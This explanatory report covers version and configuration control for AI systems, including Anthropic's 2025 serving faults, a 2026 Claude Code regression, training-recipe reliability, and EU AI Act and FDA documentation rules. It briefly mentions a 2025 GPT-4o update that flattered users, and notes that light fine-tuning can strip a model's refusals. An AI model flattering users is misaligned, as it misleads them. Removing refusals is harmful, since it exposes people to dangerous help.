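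| Fault | Main dates | Models | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Servers produced corrupted text | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Not stated |
| Software discarded likely words | Late August to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not stated |

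The routing fault sent some short requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could read much longer documents. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic balanced traffic made the fault far more common. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. Once a message had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation usually went there too. The fault was much less common on Amazon's cloud service, where it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and it hardly affected customers using Google's.

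The corrupted text came from a misconfiguration on servers using Google's chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to a word or character that should almost never appear, so an English answer could contain Thai or Chinese characters.

The third fault was in the code that chooses each word. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the serving software removes the unlikely ones before choosing among the rest. Anthropic used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens because it was faster. The method should have made errors only among the least likely candidates, but it could sometimes drop the most likely token.

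Anthropic had unknowingly hidden this fault for months. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler for Google's chips converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers, so different parts of the program could produce different results for which token was most likely. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for an occasional dropped token. In August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, they removed the workaround and exposed the fault in the approximate method. A good change log would have recorded why the workaround was there, but it could not have recorded a fault that nobody had discovered.

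### Why Anthropic took weeks to find them

Anthropic's tests did not capture the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A rare fault is also hard to detect by testing. If the routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, only about eight of 1,000 unrelated test questions would have gone to the wrong servers. Because the routing was sticky, a long test conversation that started on the right server would probably have stayed there.

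The token fault was even harder to reproduce. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault could behave differently when engineers switched on debugging tools. Anthropic also had no good way to connect complaints with recent changes to its servers. When complaints rose on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to that day's traffic change.

Privacy controls also slowed the work. Anthropic explained that they limit engineers' access to user conversations, particularly ones not submitted as feedback (quoted in Willison, 2025). Engineers therefore could not examine many of the answers they needed to see.

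Anthropic changed its list of affected models during the investigation. *Model output quality* (2025), its public incident log, reported on 9 September that the company had resolved two faults. Three days later, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the models affected by one of them. Airlines in the A320 recall could read a part number from each computer, but Claude users had no equivalent way to check which server had produced an answer.

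Anthropic responded with more sensitive tests, which it ran continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), thought the company relied too much on general quality tests and apparently lacked unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. His criticism seems fair for the token fault, because directly testing whether the code kept the most likely token would have been far more sensitive than testing Claude's overall quality.

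The repair could also slightly change Claude's output. Anthropic said some customers might benefit from adjusting a setting that controls how many unlikely tokens the software can select. A complete change log would therefore include the repair as well as the faults.

All this makes a strong case for including the serving stack in an AI system's approved configuration. The configuration would have to list the routing rules, server settings, compiler version, numerical precision and the code that selects tokens. Compiler options are worth recording too, since a default compiler setting contributed to the fault at Anthropic, and developers of aircraft software already record which compiler they used.

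Anthropic had another, smaller problem that November. IsDown's *Degraded outputs quality from Haiku 4.5* (2025) reproduces a notice that a small fraction of the model's outputs had been worse than normal for about 20 hours. This time the company had a fix in place within a day. The notice gives no cause, so it is hard to judge whether the new tests contributed to the quick fix.

### One sentence in a system prompt

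In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. Customers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. It told users about the change, but most left the new default in place. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March it introduced a feature that was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, after a conversation had been idle for an hour. The feature instead kept clearing it at every later turn, so Claude repeatedly lost the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The fault had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test.

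The third change was a system prompt instruction for Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested it for several weeks without seeing any decline, then released it on 16 April. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

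A drop of that size is easy to miss. If a new prompt reduced a model's score on a test from 80% to 77%, a developer would need about 2,900 questions for each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Testing both versions on the same questions could reduce that number, but a quick check with 200 questions would probably not detect the drop.

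According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's staff were also using different builds of Claude Code from the public build. The company promised that more staff would use the public build. It now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it promised to gradually release any change that might make the model less capable.

Users had meanwhile collected their own evidence. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file) and found that Claude had shifted towards editing before researching the problem. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms match closely. Users also complained of feeling "gaslit" by the company's response, according to Fortune (2026). Good logs on the customer's side can help settle such disputes, and Laurenzo could do this analysis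 only because Claude Code sessions leave files that users can examine.

### What a training recipe can certify

Aircraft built to the same type design should be interchangeable within tolerances, so the FAA needs little further evidence for each new one from an approved factory. An AI developer that retrains its model every month might want a similar arrangement, in which an authority approves the training procedure and the developer then releases whatever models the procedure produces.

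*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) tested how reliable such a procedure is. It defines a recipe as everything that determines the result of training except chance, including the base model, the data, the training settings, the software and a rule for what varies at random. Each run of the recipe produces different weights because chance affects the order of the examples and the starting values of any new parts of the model.

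A review of the documentation for 300 popular fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face found only three model cards that gave results from more than one training run, and none that reported how often training failed. In a random sample of 200, more than half the cards listed the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. A user who trains with the same seed on new data or different hardware will still get a different model, so publishing the seed makes a recipe look more reproducible than it is.

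Choi and colleagues then trained nine models, with between 110 million and 15 billion parameters, to recognise false answers to questions. They used four sizes of training set for each model, which gave 36 recipes, and ran each recipe 59 times, or 2,124 runs in total. A run failed if its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and false answers) was below 70%, compared with the 50% that guessing would score.

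One recipe, based on the model RoBERTa-large, shows why an average is misleading. Most of its runs scored about 97%, but 12 of the 59 failed, several with scores close to guessing. The average was 88%, a score almost no run achieved. A developer who approved every recipe with an average above 70% would have approved 27 of the 36, and 15 of those 27 failed in more than one run in ten.

Choi and colleagues propose a "recipe card" that reports the number of runs, the number of failures and an upper limit on the true failure rate. If none of N runs fails, the limit is 1 − δ^(1/N), where δ is the accepted chance that the limit is too low. At 90% confidence (δ = 0.1), the limit is about 37% after five successful runs, just under 10% after 22 and 3.8% after 59.

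The rule is strict, and only nine of the 36 recipes passed. One recipe that failed three times in 59 runs, an observed rate of 5%, did not pass because its true rate could have been as high as 11%, above the 10% limit. When Choi and colleagues made the decision from half the runs and checked it against the rest, recipes approved under the rule exceeded the limit in 0.6% of cases, compared with nearly half for approvals based on the average.

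Approval of a training procedure on one dataset did not carry over to new data. A procedure based on BERT-base, a small language model, never failed in 59 runs on the original task. When Choi and colleagues applied it to other data, it failed in 20 of 29 runs on conversations and five of 29 on summaries. Changing the procedure can matter just as much. Mistral-7B failed 21% of the time with one set of training settings and instructions, and 2% with another.

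With enough runs, a developer can certify that a recipe rarely misses a stated score on a stated test, but not that the next model will reach that score, because it might be one of the failures. So each new set of weights needs its own tests, much as EASA's proposed table of changes requires new training evidence even when only the training software has changed. The failure rate is more useful for deciding whether to adopt a recipe or how many attempts to allow for. It could also strengthen a plan for future updates that a regulator approves in advance.

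The certificate also depends on testing for the right behavior. OpenAI could have trained its April 2025 update 59 times and had every run pass its release tests, because none of those tests measured flattery.

The computing power required also limits the use of recipe cards. A card takes at least 22 times as much as a single run for a 10% failure limit at 90% confidence, and 459 times as much for a 1% limit at 99%. In the study, 59 runs took about seven minutes for BERT-base and 2.6 hours for the largest model. A frontier developer would not train a whole model 22 times to produce a recipe card, though it might repeat a short final stage of training. The study's failure rates may not apply to frontier models, because Choi and colleagues only adapted fairly small models to narrow tasks.

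An outsider would also struggle to check a recipe card. The developer could leave out failed runs, and an auditor could test the claim only by repeating the training with the original data. But a few repeats might expose a false claim. If a card gave a limit of 3.8% and three of an auditor's first five runs failed, something would clearly be wrong.

### Keeping old versions available

Developers cannot recreate a model exactly by retraining it, so they have to preserve the original. Software developers who use a model through an API can often choose a dated snapshot, a version that the provider promises not to replace. In March 2025 OpenAI gave developers an improved GPT-4o under the name "chatgpt-4o-latest", which always refers to the newest version. It planned to add the improvements to a dated model some weeks later. A company with a tested product would generally be safer using the dated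 model.

To keep snapshots available, providers have to reserve expensive chips for old models that few people use. Customers who stay on a snapshot may also miss safety fixes. Snapshots don't last long by aviation standards. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in July 2026 and plans to retire it there for most users on 23 December. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1, it automatically moved existing conversations to newer models.

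A dated model name doesn't protect customers from changes to the serving stack. Anthropic's API identified Sonnet 4 by a dated name, and the 2025 faults still affected requests made through the API.

Storing weights is much cheaper than serving them. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This promise is valuable because an investigator could in principle run a model years after its retirement. But the company would also have to keep the serving code and a system that could run it, and nobody could enforce the promise if the company closed. A retention rule should also cover versions that the developer withdrew after a few days, which investigators are most likely to want.

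### Replaying an old answer

Even with the right weights and software, repeating a request may produce a different answer. Most products choose among likely tokens at random. A developer can record the random seed or always choose the most likely token, but the arithmetic can still vary because computers round their results, which makes the order of addition matter. For example, with rounding to three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first and then adding their sum to 1,000 gives 1,010.

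A server usually processes requests from many users together, and the size of the group can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, which can slightly change the result. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token may then differ too. Engineers can write numerical code that always adds in the same order, but it tends to run more slowly.

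Such code would have helped Anthropic's engineers, because a prompt that triggered the token fault would have triggered it every time. It would not show whether an answer was good, and a request could be replayed only if the provider's log contained everything the model received, including the system prompt as well as the user's question.

Another approach is regression testing, in which the developer reruns a fixed set of questions after every change and looks for differences. This takes computing and staff time, especially if the developer has to test every combination of model, chip and product. The tests also miss any behaviour that nobody thought to include. They are more useful if they run through the public product, where they can catch changes to the prompt or the routing.

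Memory and document retrieval can also change a model's answers without any update from the developer. ChatGPT and similar products can remember facts from a user's earlier conversations, so each user has a slightly different system. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Models also retrieve documents from the web or a private database. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced healthcare configurations of its models that can search a dedicated medical index. If someone adds a misleading article to such an index, the model's advice could change overnight while the weights, prompt and serving code stay the same.

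The four methods deal with these changes very differently:

| What changes | Dated snapshot | Stored weights | Reproducible answers | Regression tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Prevents the change for customers who choose it | Let an auditor run the old version | Reveal a difference if someone repeats an old request | Catch it if they cover the affected behaviour |
| Routing or numerical code | Misses it | Miss it | Reveal it if the replay uses the live system | Catch it if they run on the live system often enough |
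| System prompt | Misses it if the provider writes the prompt | Miss it | Require a saved copy of the prompt | Catch it if they run through the product |
| User's memory | Misses it | Miss it | Require a saved copy of the memory | Usually miss it, since test accounts have little history |
| Retrieved documents | Misses it | Miss it | Require saved copies of the documents | May catch it if they use live search |

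Saving every prompt, memory and document would let an auditor reconstruct almost any answer, but would also create a huge archive of private conversations. A provider could reduce the risk by keeping only version numbers and hashes for most requests, and storing full copies for a short time or when a user reports a problem. If a user later supplied their own copy of a conversation, the provider could use the hash to confirm that it was genuine and the version numbers to identify the configuration that produced it.

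## The technical file under the EU AI Act

Providers of AI models mostly decide which old versions, prompts and test results to keep. The EU AI Act will remove some of that freedom for high-risk systems, which include software that sorts CVs or scores loan applicants, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) will have to write the technical file before release. For these two uses, the duty starts on 2 December 2027 under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July. Developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep a separate file since August 2025.

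### What goes into the file

The file must contain at least nine items, which this table takes from the European Commission's *Annex IV*. The last column gives the nearest aviation document, though some of the matches are loose:

| Item | What the provider must describe | Nearest aviation document |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Intended purpose, version and its relation to earlier versions, software, hardware, instructions for use | Data sheet and flight manual |
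| 2. Development | Design choices and the reasons for them, architecture, training data, human oversight, planned changes, tests, cybersecurity | Type design and compliance reports |
| 3. Operation | Accuracy overall and for particular groups of people, limitations, foreseeable harms | Operating limits |
| 4. Metrics | Why the chosen measures of performance suit this system | Agreed methods of showing compliance |
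| 5. Risk management | How the provider finds and reduces risks | System safety assessment |
| 6. Changes | Relevant changes the provider has made during the system's life | Record of design changes |
| 7. Standards | The harmonised standards it applied, or how it met the requirements without them | Certification basis |
| 8. Declaration | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity | Statement of compliance |
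| 9. Monitoring | How the provider will evaluate the system after release | Reporting of faults in service |

Some of this would have helped the 737 MAX investigators. Item 2 includes the assumptions behind the main design choices. Boeing had kept its own assumptions in internal sheets that the FAA did not receive. Item 2 also includes test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

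The list is weaker on identifying exactly what the provider tested. It does not require a hash of the weights or a full list of configuration items. The provider must give the versions of "relevant software or firmware" and describe the intended hardware, which would probably have covered the compiler behind one of Claude's faults in 2025. But a provider could decide that its routing rules were not relevant and leave them out. Item 6 covers only changes that the provider made, so it might not cover a cloud company's update to the numerical code. The provider also does not have to record a decision not to repeat a test, the decision that mattered most for MCAS.

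### Logs, monitoring and incident reports

Article 11 of the Act requires the provider to keep the file up to date but sets no deadline for updates, so the file for a product that changes every week could easily become outdated.

The file describes the design, so an investigator also needs a record of what a particular system did. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people notice new risks and substantial changes, and check how the system works in use. The Act specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those systems must log the start and end of each use, the database they searched, any input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 gives the provider of a recruitment system more discretion and doesn't expressly require logs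 to show which model version produced each score.

Under Article 19 the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, set a different period. Article 26 gives the same duty to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Airlines in Europe keep their technical logs for 36 months. Six months is short for some purposes. An employer that reviews its hiring every December might discover that the system had been scoring older applicants too low, but find that the logs from the spring had already been deleted.

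Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a plan that forms part of the technical file. The Commission was going to impose a common template for this plan, but the 2026 amendment replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

The provider must also report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines these as incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

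- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under Article 73, the provider normally has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but only 10 for a death and 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For a hosted system, the safest course would be to save a copy of the whole configuration before fixing anything.

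### Who examines the file

Unlike an airliner's type design, most technical files will go unread by anyone outside the provider before the system is released. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of stand-alone systems for recruitment, credit, education and most other high-risk uses assess themselves. The provider checks its own quality system, examines its own technical file and confirms that it developed the system as the file describes.

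Biometric systems are the main exception. The provider can choose between assessing itself and hiring a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards. It must use a notified body if the standards do not exist and the Commission has not issued common specifications in their place.

A notified body that examines the file can see the training and test data, and can request more tests or run its own. As a last resort, it can ask for the trained model, including its parameters. To relieve the shortage of assessors, the European Union temporarily allowed notified bodies approved under certain product laws to assess AI in products covered by those laws, if their existing approval covered requirements such as independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

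Authorities can demand any provider's file after a system is released. The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Its officials can enter a company's premises, copy records and order the company to retain documents. A company that resists an inspection can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

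### When a change makes a new system

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Recital 128 seems to set a lower threshold, because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves. The recital's wording is still more practical for a retrained model, because nobody knows whether retraining has affected compliance until someone tests the model.

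Article 43(4) contains an exemption for systems that continue to learn after release, such as those that adjust themselves using feedback from their users. Changes to such a system do not count as substantial modifications if the provider planned them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical file. Most developers instead retrain a model privately and then release a new frozen version, which fits the exemption's wording less well. But a planned retraining still seems not to count as a substantial modification, because the definition of that term already excludes planned changes.

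Annex IV requires a description of the planned changes, the technical means of keeping the system compliant, and test reports that cover those changes. A provider therefore could not simply reserve the right to improve its model from time to time.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that the idea of a substantial change comes from EU product law. Under the Commission's Blue Guide to that law, a change is substantial if it takes a product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. The manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect, and a software update can count as maintenance if the product still complies. The US rule for changed aircraft also limits new work to the affected areas, and the two rules are equally hard to apply to retraining.

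### Four changes to a recruitment system

Suppose a small company sells a system that reads CVs and ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. The system uses a language model rented from a larger developer and a scoring component that the company trained itself. In its technical file, the company plans to retrain the scoring component every six months on new applications of the same kind. It will release each new version only if the system still passes its accuracy tests and shortlists women at a rate at least 90% of the rate for men.

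A security patch might replace a faulty code library that extracts text from PDF files. This is normally maintenance, so the company would only have to record the change and the new software version. It should still rerun its tests, because the patch could affect the AI's accuracy even if nobody thought of it as a change to the AI. For example, if the new library scrambled CVs laid out in two columns, the system would miss some applicants' qualifications.

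After the first planned retraining, the system shortlists 30% of men and 28.5% of women in the test set. The women's rate is 95% of the men's, which is within the plan, so the company can release the new version without another conformity assessment. After the second retraining, the figures are 30% and 25.5%, and the ratio has fallen to 85%, which is outside the plan. The company then has to correct the model, keep the old one, or seek to justify a different limit, which would need a new assessment.

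**A new base model.** The larger developer retires the language model, and the company switches to its successor. Unless the company planned for this replacement, the change is probably substantial, because it could alter the system's accuracy, its treatment of different groups and its resistance to attack. Better average scores would not rule this out. The company would have had difficulty planning for the replacement, because it could not have included test reports on a model that did not yet exist.

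If an employer that bought the system starts using it to decide which staff to promote, that is a substantial modification even if the employer has not changed the software, because the Act lists promotion separately from recruitment as a high-risk use. Article 25 makes the employer the provider of the modified system, so the employer must carry out a conformity assessment and produce a technical file. The original provider must help by supplying documentation, describing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing.

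In the first three cases, the company decides for itself whether the change is substantial and, if it is, carries out the new assessment. Boeing made a similar judgement about MCAS, but it had an FAA office overseeing it. A market surveillance authority could overrule the recruitment company, but it would probably learn of the change only after a complaint.

### Changes that are harder to classify

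Schnurr describes several cases in which the Act is unclear. If an employer extends a system from entry-level jobs to every job it advertises, the system is still used for recruitment but affects more people. If the employer lowers the shortlist cut-off on a settings page, the risks may change although nobody has altered the code or the training data.

A chain of systems is harder still. In one of his examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different companies. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and later systems use its score to advise on anaesthetics and to decide when to alert ward staff. The first company then recalibrates its system on newer data, as planned. That system becomes more accurate, but the alert system may get worse because it now receives scores unlike those used to validate it. No company has made a substantial modification. A similar gap affected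 the 737 MAX's sensor, which had not been altered.

Testing an update on real users, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, can also cause problems under the Act. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. To run such a test before release, the provider of a high-risk system must have a testing plan, register the test and obtain the participants' informed consent. If a provider tries an update on some users of a system already on sale, it may be unclear whether the provider is testing the new version or has already deployed it.

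Schnurr recommends that routine updates stay outside the rules on substantial modification, because providers might otherwise avoid improving their systems. He also suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks on whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. Apple, Booking.com, Microsoft and other members of a Brussels think tank supported or advised on the series that includes his paper, and these companies would benefit from a lenient rule. Even so, the periodic checks seem sensible, and the US rule for changed aircraft has a similar safeguard. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

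### The file for general-purpose models

The developer of the language model that the recruitment system is built on must keep a different file. Article 53 and Annex XI of the Act require it to cover the model's tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters, licence and design choices. The file must also describe the training process, the source and selection of the data, the computing power and the energy used. The developer has to give the file to the AI Office or a national authority only on request. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must also document evaluations and adversarial testing.

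The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form for this information. The form shows which entries are for the AI Office, for national authorities and for companies that build on the model. Developers that sign this part of the code agree to keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. They also agree to answer requests from those companies within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, but both must still comply with Article 53.

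A company that trains someone else's model further may become the provider of a new general-purpose model. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, this depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical guide, the Commission treats the company as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original model was trained on 10 trillion tokens, a company that continued the same kind of training would reach the limit after about 3.3 trillion more, while fine-tuning a model to read CVs might take a few million.

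This limit is easy to apply, and it spares many small companies from documenting a model they have barely changed. But it measures only the size of a change, and a short period of further training, far below the limit, can remove a model's refusals to give dangerous help. If a company used the changed model in a high-risk system, the rules for that system would still apply. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, writing about the draft guidelines, notes that a company that integrates a model without modifying it has only the duties that apply to AI systems.

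### What a company can get from its model supplier

The recruitment company has to describe a system whose most important part came from someone else. Article 53 and Annex XII entitle it to some information from the model's developer:

| Subject | What the model's developer must provide | What the recruitment company must add |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence | The version used in each test |
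| Training data | Type, source and selection methods, where applicable | Details of the data for its own scoring component |
| Weaknesses | Enough to understand the model's capabilities and limitations | Tests on CVs, with results for different groups |
| Integration | Technical requirements, related software versions and input limits | A description of the complete system |
| Computing power and energy used in training | Nothing; only authorities can request this | The computing resources it used itself |

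None of this guarantees that the developer will warn the company before changing the model or the software that runs it, so the company would need to negotiate advance notice in its contract. Article 25 helps somewhat by requiring suppliers of models and components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information, access and assistance they will provide. In 2026, the European Union made breaching this duty punishable by a fine. A small company will still have little bargaining power against a developer with millions of customers.

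The rules are less clear for open-weight models. If a model has a free and open-source licence and does not pose a systemic risk, its developer need not produce the Annex XI or Annex XII documents. The duty to make a written agreement has an exception for open-source tools, but not for general-purpose models. It is hard to see how such an agreement would work when anyone can download the model without contacting its developer.

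A developer can also avoid having to help a customer that turns its product into a high-risk system by clearly stating that customers must not make that change. Schnurr points out that the separate duty on component suppliers has no such exception, so the developer might still have to help.

### Dates and exclusions after the 2026 amendment

The amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, just before the original rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply. The Commission had wanted the new dates to depend on whether standards and guidance were ready, but Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates, including 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

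If the harmonised standards are still not ready by December 2027, providers will have to comply without them. Under item 7 of the technical file, they would then have to describe in detail how they met each requirement. Providers of biometric systems would also need a notified body to assess their systems unless common specifications were available.

The rules are more lenient for systems already on the market. A provider that has lawfully supplied at least one unit of a "type and model" before the relevant date can keep supplying that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company that released a recruitment system in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without a technical file. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

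This resembles aviation's tolerance of older designs, but the FAA had approved the original 737, whereas many of these AI systems will never have had a conformity assessment under the Act. The exception also gives providers a reason to avoid redesigning old products. It depends on the phrase "significant changes in their designs", which is different from "substantial modification". The amendment does not explain how the two relate. It may be hard to tell when software that changes every month has become a new model.

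Several other changes reduce the number of systems that need a file under the Act:

- Machinery now follows its own safety law. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by 2 August 2028. Civil aviation already had a separate route through EASA's rules.
- An AI component that only assists users or improves convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.
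- By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where other product laws already give equivalent protection. It can then limit the Act's requirements for those products, including the ones on technical files and logs.

### Whether providers can complete the file

No provider has yet had to complete a technical file under binding rules for high-risk systems, so the evidence is indirect. Studies of public documents have found that developers disclose little about training data and often omit the history of updates. Companies may keep better records than they publish, but an update history that was never kept would be hard to reconstruct years later. The recruitment company also cannot describe another developer's training data any better than that developer has.

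Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has written a guide to the technical file, with use cases and examples. The Commission will also provide a simplified form for small and medium-sized businesses, and notified bodies must accept it. This option now extends to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees. A short form could work well if it cut the long descriptions but kept the exact versions, test results and changes. Without the versions, the file would be of little use to an investigator.

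In 2021 the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. By 2026 the European Union described the burden as "heavier than expected". It attributed this to late standards and slow preparations by national authorities, so the heavier burden is not evidence that the file's requirements are excessive. Much of the expense would probably come from testing, which a careful provider should do anyway.

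The stronger objection is that a company could spend this money on a file that no outsider ever reads. This is likely for most stand-alone systems, because their providers assess them themselves. The file would still be useful after an incident, when an authority could compare the provider's claims with its signed test reports and logs. A short file that identified every version would then be more useful than a long one that described the system in general terms.

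### Ten years or the life of the type

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical file, its quality-system documents, any decisions by notified bodies and the declaration of conformity for ten years after it places the system on the market. If the provider goes bankrupt, national rules determine how the documents remain available.

The Act defines placing on the market as the first time a provider makes a system available. On a literal reading, a provider that released a system in January 2028 could discard the file in January 2038, even if employers were still using the system. A substantial modification would create a new system and start another ten-year retention period. The duty to keep the file current might prevent a provider from discarding it while the system was still on sale, but the Act does not specify how that duty affects the retention period.

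In aviation, the holder of a type certificate must keep the design data and deal with safety problems for as long as aircraft of that type remain in service. A ten-year limit counted from first approval would have let Boeing discard the 737's original file in 1977. Few AI systems will last as long as the 737, but the Act's ten years may be too short for one inside a lift or a medical scanner.

Article 18 requires providers to keep documents, but does not mention the model's weights or the software needed to run them. Nine years after a system goes on the market, an investigator might have a full description of a model that no longer exists. Anthropic's voluntary promise to preserve the weights of its released models goes further than the Act in this respect.

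Responsibility also transfers more easily than in aviation. When a customer substantially modifies a high-risk system, the customer replaces the original company as the provider of that system, although the original company must still cooperate with the customer. Schnurr finds no direct duty on the customer to tell the original company about the modification. If the original company later discovered a fault in its ranking software, it might not know that an employer was using a modified copy to decide promotions.

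## Pre-approved updates to medical AI in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, reviews a manufacturer's plan for updating a device before the device goes on sale. The manufacturer can then release the updates described in the plan without a new application for each one. The EU AI Act also exempts planned changes from a new assessment, but most providers will judge their own plans.

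By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,247 devices that use AI, up from fewer than 100 in 2018, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. Hospitals buy new scanners and treat different patients over time, so a model that was accurate at release can become less accurate if nobody retrains it. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that without plans for pre-approved updates, the approval process could delay improvements that would benefit patients.

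### The law and the guidance

A manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress created an exception, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, a change needs no new application if it is consistent with a predetermined change control plan the FDA has authorised. The device must already be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot get it authorised by promising to improve it later.

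Section 515C also limits the use of updated devices as a basis for later approvals. Many devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. If the earlier device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare its device with the version the FDA reviewed. Otherwise, a new device could qualify by resembling an updated version that the FDA had never examined.

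The FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and replaced it in August 2025 with *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The new guidance covers what a plan must include, how the FDA reviews it and when a change still needs an application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device can legally become "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can then seek to seize it or stop its sale.

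### The three parts of a plan

The earlier edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), describes the parts of a plan in detail. In the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific, testable changes. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether updates will install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

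In the modification protocol, the manufacturer describes how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version. If a plan required comparison only with the latest version and allowed a loss of one percentage point per update, five updates could reduce a device's accuracy from 95% to 90% without failing a test. The protocol also covers how the manufacturer will tell users about an update and monitor the device afterwards. A new version generally needs a new device identifier, much as each version of the A320's flight-control software had its own part number.

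In the impact assessment, the manufacturer evaluates the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect. Reviewers of the 737 MAX found that aviation's rule for changed products handled cumulative effects poorly, so requiring manufacturers to consider them here seems valuable. However, the manufacturer writes the assessment before the retrained models exist, so it is partly a prediction.

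The FDA illustrates the limits of a plan with invented devices:

| Device | Change the plan allows | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms while keeping enough sensitivity | Predicting that a patient will become unstable before it happens |
| Skin lesion software | Use on two more smartphones with good enough cameras | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
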